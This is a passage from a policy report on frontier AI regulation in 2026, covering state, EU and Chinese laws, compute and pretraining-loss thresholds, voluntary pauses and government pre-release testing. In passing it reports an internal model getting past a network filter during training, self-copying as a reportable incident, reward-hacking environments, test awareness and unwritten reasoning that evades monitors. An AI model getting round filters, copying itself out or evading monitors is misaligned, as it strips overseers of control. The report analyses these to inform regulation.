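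Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a third law on 6 July 2026 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It has the same thresholds and definition of catastrophe and New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but developers must renew their filing every year instead of every two. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the filing and whistleblower rules start in 2027 and the framework and audit requirements in 2028. The sections on release reports and incidents give no later date, so they appear to start in 2027 too.

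The new element in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is an annual audit. Each year a large developer must hire an independent firm to check whether it has complied with the Act's rules on frameworks and reports. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. Auditors get access to everything they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the company has published, but the company may require them to read this material on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report, and the state is entitled only to the redacted copy.

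An auditor in this system checks whether the company did what it promised, so a company that faithfully follows a weak framework should pass. The audit is still useful because the other state laws leave companies to describe their own compliance, and without it a regulator would have little evidence except published documents and whistleblowers.

### Can Washington override the states?

Davis Wright Tremaine regards the three laws together as a de facto national standard, since developers are unlikely to build one version of a model for Illinois and another for Ohio. Many people in Washington would prefer a federal standard, or no standard at all. A federal statute can override state law (pre-emption). Congress considered doing this in 2025 through a moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1.

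President Trump then issued Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. An executive order binds federal agencies but cannot by itself cancel a state statute, so this one pressures states, including by threatening to withhold federal funds. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* credits it with rolling back or narrowing laws in Colorado, Utah and Texas, but it did not stop the laws in California, New York or Illinois. When the Illinois bill was awaiting the governor's decision in June 2026, its sponsor dismissed a threat from Trump, according to Fortune (2026).

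Congress may yet pre-empt the states' laws with a similar national one. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. The draft would build on the states' framework and make it national, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026), but it has not become law.

No federal statute currently displaces the California, New York or Illinois laws, but all three make some provision for federal rules. California's law does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. California and New York can also let developers meet their incident-reporting duty by complying with an equivalent federal rule. Illinois would let developers comply with federal rules instead of its whole Act, but only if those rules also required independent audits.

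### The European Union

The AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Every provider has to keep technical documentation, tell businesses that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, secure the model and the hardware it runs on, and evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. An open licence exempts a provider from some of the documentation unless the model has systemic risk.

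The Act states these duties in a few sentences. A code of practice, drafted by independent experts and published by the Commission in July 2025, supplies the detail. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed, and Meta declined. The code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and requires a framework much like California's. It also requires lighter evaluations at set points during development, and a report to the Commission's AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, with a short extension in some cases.

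Under the code, signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The five-day category includes the theft of model weights and a model copying itself to an outside system, whether or not anyone is hurt, so the code covers events that the American definitions do not.

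The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to give companies more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk uses such as hiring. The law firm Steptoe confirms that the amendments neither suspended nor postponed the duties on general-purpose models. The amendments also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, lists exceptions, including systems used by courts, police, border authorities and financial institutions.

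The European Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate models and restrict access to the market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026), and it can have a model withdrawn or recalled. Under its procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), inspectors may demand the source code, the weights and the same access that the company's own employees have. They may also make the company switch off logs that would show what they looked at. In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage and the Commission sees prima facie evidence of an infringement, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

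*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers began. The Commission is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so for now the Commission can use its full powers only on newer models.

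The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information under the EU AI Act on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, which went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published a training summary or joined informal talks with the AI Office. The requests are a preliminary step and imply no finding of wrongdoing. In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies and was also looking into that summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described as the first test of enforcement. Lawyers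 disagree about whether the Act applies to a model that is still in testing.

### China

China's main rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, apply to any company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, regardless of the company's size or how much compute it used. Companies and universities that develop or use a model without offering it to the public are exempt, so the rules largely don't cover training and internal use. However, a company that launches a public service must have obtained its training data lawfully and respected copyright and privacy.

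A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most general chatbots, needs a security assessment and a filing with the internet regulator before launch. A technical standard from 2024 sets out much of the assessment. The company assembles at least 2,000 test questions, tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, and must show that at least 90 percent of the answers are acceptable. It must also show that the model refuses at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse. Much of the assessment concerns political and other illegal content, so a model could pass and still be very good at finding vulnerabilities in banking software.

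In China, a provider that finds illegal output after launch must stop it, report it to the authorities and correct the model, for example by further training. It must also act against users who break the law. Most penalties come from existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws don't cover a violation, the regulator can issue warnings, order corrections or suspend the service.

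### Permission and disclosure

None of these laws requires a company to get permission before it trains a model. New York and Illinois come closest, since a large developer may not train there without filing, but the filing gives the state no power over the training. In the EU, a company must notify the Commission that a large model exists or is coming, but it does not have to wait for an answer.

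Neither the EU nor the American states require a permit for release. China's filing works in practice as a permit to offer a service to the public, because a company cannot lawfully launch without completing it. The European Commission's power to keep a model off the market resembles a permit, but the burden of proof is on the Commission rather than the company. The Commission must first find signs of an infringement, and must do so quickly with a small staff. The American state statutes give regulators no comparable power. New York's legislature voted to ban some releases but later dropped the ban.

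At every stage, the three states require companies to do little more than disclose information and keep their own promises. Only the EU adds a general duty to reduce the risks a company finds. Internal use is the least regulated stage. The three states require a confidential summary, and neither the EU nor China has a duty specific to it.

There is a decent case for starting this way. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, even as governments have become less keen on regulation. Disclosure takes little extra effort for a company that already does the safety work, and legislators don't need to know in advance which test a model should pass. California's legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily but not all reported enough, and a statute can make reporting consistent.

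The penalties are a weaker point. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine is $300 million, while California's is $1 million per violation, or about an hour's revenue. California's fine alone would hardly deter the company from hiding a bad test result, though a lawsuit from the attorney general might embarrass it, and a false statement could bring other legal trouble.

The outright bans in these laws apply to particular products. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act prohibit systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or sexual images of children. According to the explanatory text in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), providers may still develop the technical capability. They may not put such a system on the market, or supply a general one without reasonable safeguards when this misuse is foreseeable, and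 nobody may use a system to make such images. The protocol on blinding lasers similarly bans transfer and use but not development.

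## Controls on training

A rule on training has three parts: a measure that officials choose in advance, a value that triggers the rule, and a consequence for crossing it. The consequence can be a duty to notify somebody, a licence requirement, a cap, or a ban. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the mildest of these, requiring companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 if the data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but laws in California, New York and Illinois still use the 10^26 figure.

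### Counting the operations

A common rule of thumb puts the computing needed for pretraining at 6 × parameters × tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it trains on. For each token, the chips do about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a guess, and then about twice that much work to trace the error back through the model. That comes to six operations per parameter per token. For a model with a trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

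6 × 10^12 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations

A training run of 9 × 10^25 operations is nine times the EU's trigger of 10^25 and just under California's 10^26. An inspector could check the figure against the hardware. If 50,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, they need about 52 days to reach that total.

Fairly small changes can move this model across a regulatory threshold. California also counts post-training. If that makes up 10 to 20 percent of the total, as in the mid-2025 estimate, the total is between 1.0 and 1.1 × 10^26 operations, which is at or just above California's threshold. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. If this model used a tenth of its parameters at a time, pretraining would take 9 × 10^24 operations, which is below both California's threshold and the EU's.

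Deciding what belongs in the total is also hard. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* discusses using a larger model to generate training data for a smaller one. The EU's AI Act counts the computing used to generate such data, while California's statute does not mention it. A developer could therefore correctly report different totals for the same model to the EU and California.

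### The case for compute thresholds

Heim and Koessler (2024) argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute was the most suitable measure then available for deciding which general-purpose models deserve a regulator's attention. Training compute rises with a model's capabilities and risks. Developers can quantify it before there is a model to test, and outsiders can verify the figure. Large training runs are expensive, so a high threshold excludes universities and small firms.

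They recommended using compute only as a first filter. Crossing the threshold should trigger a notice to the regulator, then evaluations and a risk assessment, whose results should determine which safeguards the developer needs. The EU follows this approach fairly closely. A provider whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP may argue that it does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing such risk.

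The measure suited how companies built models at the time. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that ever larger pretraining runs needed enormous amounts of chips and energy, which regulators could track. Researchers had also found "scaling laws", regular relationships between the size of a run and the quality of the resulting model, so officials could roughly predict how good the next model would be and prepare for it.

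The number of models a fixed threshold covers depends on how fast the industry grows. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26 (90 percent intervals). Kumar and Manning expected each year to add more models than the year before. A threshold meant for a handful of companies would then cover many ordinary products, and the Commission's evaluation unit is small. They also considered a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far and covers every model within a factor of ten of it. On their median forecast, this would cover 14 to 16 new models a year, which a small office could probably manage.

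### Capable models below the line

The forecast implies that thresholds may cover too many models, but more recent evidence suggests that they also miss some of the most capable ones. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan (2026), its chief science officer, attributed this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* to better algorithms, which have driven most of the recent growth in capability. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Kaplan thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run.

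Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and weaker model, although Epoch expected GPT-6 to reverse the pattern.

California requires a release report only for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOPs, so a developer that has trained one such model doesn't have to file a report for a better one that took less computing. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that a 10^26 threshold would miss some capable models if regulators relied on it alone, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June 2026 Anthropic has wanted the threshold for large developers set at 10^25. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. That makes the proposal more credible, though a rich company can also handle the paperwork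 more easily than a small one.

Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 operations would help for a while. It would also cover the hundred or more models that Kumar and Manning forecast, and if algorithms keep improving, capable models will eventually fall below 10^25 as well. A threshold that moves with the largest training run could make the problem worse. If somebody trains a model with 10^27 operations, the threshold rises to 10^26, and most of the 2026 Claude models fall below it.

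Kaplan still calls computing perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. But the link between the size of one training run and the strength of the resulting model has weakened. Regulators may still learn something useful about a company from its total computing, which is an argument for the entity-based triggers that Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer.

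### Pretraining loss as a yardstick

Two weeks before Anthropic's disclosure, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a different measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published on 22 November 2026. He argued for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Engineers give the pretrained model text that they kept out of its training data and record the probability it assigns to each token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, so lower is better and a perfect predictor would score zero. Pachocki calls the same number log-perplexity and reports it for OpenAI's own internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, meaning it typically gave the right token a probability of about 37 percent. A score of 0.76 corresponds to about 47 percent.

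Pachocki argues that this one number has tracked the arrival of new abilities for years, while ordinary benchmarks go out of date. GPT-3.5 could hold a conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. Very strong abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began solving open mathematical problems one after another. Pachocki expects further abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He also thinks AI could produce a rush of discoveries about pretraining as soon as 2027, faster than researchers learn to monitor the resulting models.

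He therefore proposed common limits, based on loss and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example is a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought).

Zvi Mowshowitz collected reactions to the proposal, including one from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, who remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. This makes it hard to choose a limit. A limit of 0.70 would stop developers at a point where something new is likely to happen, but nobody could say in advance whether 0.72 would have been safe.

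Pachocki acknowledged other weaknesses. Developers test on different data, and the score does not correspond to any task that people care about. Text is never fully predictable, so the loss can never reach zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. As models approach that minimum, smaller falls in loss will mean larger gains in ability, which makes it hard to space out a series of limits. He also noted that reasoning adds a great deal of capability without lowering the loss.

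#### Kaplan's figures

Kaplan's reply on 4 December concentrated on that last weakness. Companies normally keep their loss curves secret, but he published Anthropic's. He also compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
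| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Suppose the industry had agreed not to train any model with a loss below 0.89. That limit would have allowed GPT-4o, o1 and o3 but stopped GPT-4.5, which scored 12 points below o3. Any limit between 0.876 and 0.902 gives the same result. A limit above 0.902 would stop o3, but it would also stop GPT-4.5, so no limit could stop o3 and allow GPT-4.5. Nor could any limit separate GPT-4o from o1, although their scores differ by more than 15 points. OpenAI had added most of o1's and o3's extra ability through reinforcement learning, after the point at which it measures loss.

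Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability, not an upper one. A low loss is therefore good evidence that a model is strong, but a model with a high loss may also be strong.

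Outsiders cannot fully check these scores. hugobowne, in *Epoch AI*, explains that Anthropic's index relies mostly on internal benchmarks and that its scores are not comparable with Epoch's public ones. But evidence independent of the index also supports Kaplan's point. Mowshowitz noticed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses on OpenAI's graph, although they are almost three years apart. A cap on loss would have captured almost none of OpenAI's progress in that period, except for GPT-4.5.

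The relationship between loss and score looks closer in Anthropic's figures for 2026. The ranking by loss almost matches the ranking by score, from Fable 5 (loss 0.250, score 169.9) to an unreleased model from November (loss 0.225, score 186.3). The one exception is an internal model from August, which had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but a slightly lower score. So loss may be a decent guide to the order of one company's recent models, but it is a worse guide to the size of the gaps between them. 机器之心 reports a METR analysis that found OpenAI's loss falling roughly 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, without a matching acceleration in capability.

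#### Gaming the number, and what labs would do instead

Kaplan also thinks that a cap on loss would be easy to evade. Companies usually cheat on benchmarks to make their models look stronger, but a cap would give them a reason to make their models look weaker. A developer could change how it lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or test the model on text in an unfamiliar format. Each would worsen the loss but leave the finished model about as good, so the developer would lose almost no sales. To make a model look weak on a broad capability index, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie, and an auditor would be more likely to catch a lie than one of these changes.

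The most important safety objection to a cap on pretraining is that it would push companies towards smaller pretrained models with much heavier reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks that reward a model for good results. If an environment rewards the wrong behaviour, heavy training strengthens that behaviour, and Anthropic has linked some recent incidents to faulty environments. Kaplan cited misalignment scores from automated audits of four Claude models as evidence that larger pretrained models are safer. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2, the strongest model, 2.67, where lower is better.

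Four models from one company are not much evidence, and Kaplan called the result preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may be why it behaved better. Pachocki, by contrast, expects models with a lower loss to be harder to audit. Kaplan conceded that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, but said the models that monitor them can get stronger too. Neither company has shown which danger is greater.

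Kaplan's and Pachocki's positions are closer than the headlines suggested, since Pachocki never proposed using loss alone. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add the capability index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that he would combine these with a waiting period before a company uses a new model to build stronger ones.

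These additions would track capability better, but most of them are available only after training. A company has a compute estimate before it starts a run and a loss figure at the end of pretraining. By the time it has an index score, the model exists and someone could steal it. A regulator that wants to stop a dangerous model from being built therefore has to rely on the measures that track capability least well.

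Companies would also have to measure the same thing in the same way. Anthropic's and OpenAI's losses are in different units and come from different texts, so nobody can compare a Claude at 0.237 with a GPT at 0.761. Microsoft made a direct comparison with OpenAI's permission by testing MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's text. The model got 0.819, close to the score of the pretrained model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison worked because both companies split text into the same tokens. For companies that do not, Microsoft suggested converting the score into bits per byte of text.

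The United States and the Soviet Union had a comparable dispute over the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed in 1974, which banned underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. Each side estimated the size of the other's explosions from seismic waves, which travel differently through different rock. The United States accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, and many seismologists replied that the American method overestimated the size of Soviet tests. The treaty did not enter into force until 1990, after the two governments agreed on better ways to measure explosions. The two governments had only one kind of event to measure, and neither could make a large explosion look small by changing a setting.

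### Licences and bans

A threshold can also trigger a licensing requirement, so that a company may not start a large training run until an official approves it. Nobody has enacted this for frontier models. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, came nearest among American bills. Before starting to train a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol, but would not have needed anyone's approval.

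An official deciding on a training licence could not examine the model, because it would not exist yet. The official would have an estimate of the computing power required, the developer's security arrangements, test results from its previous model and perhaps a forecast of the training loss. Most of this is evidence about the company, so a training licence would work more like a bank licence than a drug approval. It would be fairly effective at stopping careless companies, but much less effective at stopping a careful company from training a model with an unexpected ability.

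The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes further. It would outlaw AI that surpasses humans in all areas and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it, and in November Casar described a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress.

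The list of precursors allows a ban on superintelligence to take effect before anyone builds it, whereas a test for superintelligence itself can only come back positive afterwards. But signs that appear early enough to be useful may already be present in products that people use every day. *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, a November article in the magazine Reason, makes this objection. If lawmakers chose rarer traits, the ban would affect fewer existing products but leave less time to act. Companies have not solved this problem either. On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, but *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026), an opinion column in Infobae, points out that they named no figure, deadline or referee.

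Bans on developing a weapon were easier to define than controls on AI training. Armies had already used chemical weapons, mines and cluster munitions when governments banned their development, so drafters could describe what they were banning. Where harmless and harmful items looked alike, drafters defined the ban by purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers any toxic chemical unless a state has it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. A purpose test works less well for training, because a run that makes a model good at translation and programming may also make it good at hacking, and the developer can truthfully claim a harmless purpose.

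If a law cannot define the training it restricts by purpose, it can name a capability, as Sanders and Casar do, or restrict a measurable step toward one. Nuclear test bans restrict a step, as would a cap on compute or loss. Such a cap is easier to write and enforce than a ban on superintelligence, but developers can look for another route to the same capability. A company barred from pretraining a larger model can switch immediately to reinforcement learning, while governments have few good substitutes for nuclear tests.

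One way to close that route is to limit everything a company does to make its models more capable. In August 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published ideas for domestic limits in *How to pace the US frontier*. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to define the work that a cap on research computing would cover. They wanted a definition that would still slow progress if companies relabelled their work to get round it, and that reasonable experts would apply in the same way. Counting all of an AI company's work would meet both tests. They preferred something narrower, so that companies could spend the rest of their computing on safety research and on serving customers, but they would rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss research on capabilities.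 A limit of this kind still depends on a definition, but of the work instead of the model. Most weapons treaties that ban "development" leave the word undefined, which has caused less trouble than it might have because states can do little with a weapon they may not produce, whereas an AI company can use a model as soon as it has developed it.

### Pauses that companies impose on themselves

The limits that have delayed training in 2026 were voluntary. Infobae reports that on 20 September an internal OpenAI model connected to the internet during training, which a network filter should have prevented. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models and resumed training 11 days later.

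Anthropic announced a longer delay on 30 November (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had put off pretraining its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January", mainly to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He said that no incident had prompted the decision and called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

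Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated a much smaller effect, with the delay postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The gap between six weeks and three days is plausible because staff can keep testing ideas at a smaller scale and improving existing models while a run is delayed, and the postponed run can then start with better methods. If that is right, a rule that only delays the start of pretraining would gain very little time, even if every company obeyed it.

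Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether a pause has happened. TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The company had already told investors about the delay in a filing on 26 October. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the blogger believes that Anthropic did move something. Anthropic still decides for itself when its security and alignment are good enough to resume, a decision that a regulator would make under a licensing system.

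Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomed the announcement but thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Because America's lead over China is much shorter than that, Lifland concluded that this would probably require an international agreement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* is more hopeful about what one country can do. It estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. It expects that America would lose a good part of its lead by limiting its own computing, but probably not all of it, partly because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from. Both views could be right, since a slowdown that leaves America ahead may still be far too short to solve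 the safety problem.

American companies that want to slow down together also risk being sued at home. On 12 September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind joined the call. On 18 September, four paying subscribers sued the four companies, alleging that they had agreed to hold back improvements to their products. A statutory limit would avoid this problem, because each company would be obeying the law instead of making a deal with its competitors.

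## Testing before release and the power to stop a release

Once a training run ends, officials can test what a model can do instead of guessing from its compute or loss. Most large developers put a new model through a release gate, a set of checks between training and outside access. Companies run these gates themselves under their published safety frameworks, and government testers increasingly take part.

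### From threshold to decision

Before testing, someone has to write a capability threshold, which states what a model would have to be able to do for ordinary safeguards to be too weak. The threshold has to be specific enough to test. "Can take over a company's network without human help" is better than "dangerously good at hacking" because testers can build an imitation network and see how far the model gets.

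Testers then need access to the model, but the version that customers will use doesn't help them much because its filters would block dangerous requests. If the model did poorly, testers couldn't tell whether it lacked the ability or the filters had stopped it. Developers therefore often give the US government's testers versions with weaker safeguards or none, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*.

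Elicitation, or drawing out everything the model can do, takes testers the most work. A model that fails a task after brief, half-hearted prompting may still be dangerous, so testers rewrite the instructions, give the model tools and a scaffold, let it work for a long time and repeat the task, as a determined criminal would.

Comparing the result with the threshold also takes judgement. It may be unclear whether a model "can" take over the imitation network if it succeeds in three attempts out of ten, though that rate is enough for an attacker who is free to try a hundred times. A good threshold specifies the success rate in advance and leaves a margin, because customers may get more out of the model in six months than the testers did in two weeks.

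If the model exceeds the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, such as closer monitoring, fewer customers, or classifiers (separate programs that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones). The testers should then test again with the safeguards in place to find out what a customer could still get the finished product to do, including by using jailbreaks.

Testing can block a release only if the law lets an official or a court refuse it. Otherwise, the developer decides whether to release the model, hold it back or limit who can use it, and the tests only inform that decision, even if a government runs them. Nearly all government testing of frontier models in Britain and the United States works this way, and California lets developers publish their release reports as late as launch day. China's filing requirement and the European Commission's power to keep a model off the market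 go beyond informing the developer.

### Mythos, released by degrees

In April 2026 Anthropic finished a model, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not make it generally available. The company believed that AI had become better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, Anthropic gave access to Project Glasswing, a group of technology and security companies, so that they could fix the flaws as soon as possible.

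There was outside evidence of Mythos Preview's abilities, though the law firm expected sceptics to call the announcement a publicity stunt, and a company does gain something by announcing that its product is too powerful to sell. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a simulated 32-step network attack built by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. A month later, a newer version finished it in six of ten, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had managed before, in three of ten attempts.

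In June Anthropic released the next model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone and had extra safeguards that blocked high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it. Anthropic did the same on 1 September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. By then, it was also using the abilities of Mythos 5.1 in a security product, Claude Security, which any customer on its business plan could buy.

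The same weights were therefore on the market in three forms: with filters for the public, inside a single-purpose product for businesses, and with looser safeguards for vetted users. A regulator asked to approve "the model" would have to say which form it was approving, because the weights alone do not determine how dangerous a release is.

Releasing a model in stages gives defenders a head start, which is valuable when the same skill can be used to find a flaw and to exploit it. It also lets one company choose which banks and software firms get the best protection first. The head start lasts only until a competitor sells an equally capable model without the restrictions.

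### The American arrangements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department, tests AI models for the US government. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with it since 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware) notes that the agreements are voluntary and that CAISI has no permanent legal standing, so a future administration could close it fairly easily. Reports the day before had suggested that Mythos had prompted the White House to consider a compulsory review before release.

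President Trump signed a milder measure on 2 June, an order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under it, the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence, leads a classified process for measuring how good models are at cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether a model qualifies, and may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. The order states that nothing in the section on this process authorises a compulsory licence or preclearance for new models.

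An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Some officials had publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves drugs, but both versions of the text ruled out that approach.

The order sets up most of a release gate but does not include the power to refuse a release. Its benchmarks measure only cyber capabilities, not other dangers such as help with biological weapons. Because the benchmarks are secret, developers cannot train a model to do well or badly on them. However, the law firm Ropes & Gray points out that a developer may also not know in advance whether its model crosses the threshold, and that the public gets no chance to comment on the criteria. Officials finished the voluntary framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House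 framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

A voluntary scheme can still put pressure on companies. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues expect that a developer that stays out could be at a disadvantage in seeking government contracts, though the order sets no penalty (*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*).

#### The June shutdown

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government stopped a release by another route. The Commerce Department used export-control law, which restricts sending sensitive technology to foreigners, to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The company presumably had no quick way to check everyone's nationality. Two weeks later the government allowed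 some "trusted" American organisations to use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

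None of this contradicted the 2 June order, whose disclaimer says only that the order itself creates no licence. But in practice, two companies needed the government's agreement before they could sell freely, under rules they could not have read beforehand. Under an ordinary licensing law, a company would at least know what it had to show and how long the review could take.

On 29 September six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord with Trump. They agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and report to an independent board committee. The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

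### Withdrawing a model

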